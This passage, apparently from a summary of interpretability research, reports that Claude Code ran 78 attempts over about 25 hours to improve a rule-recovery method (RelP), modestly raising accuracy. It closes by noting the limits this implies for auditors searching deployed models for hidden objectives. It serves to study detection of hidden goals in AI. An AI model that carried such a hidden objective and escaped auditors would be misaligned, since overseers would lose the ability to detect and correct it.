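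They also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these results. Its best version still used RelP and raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7% to 82.7%, mainly through better prompts and automatically generated candidate rules. It found no new source of useful information inside the models, even though every fact in the rule appeared explicitly in the prompt. An auditor searching a deployed model for a hidden objective would not usually have such a list of candidates.
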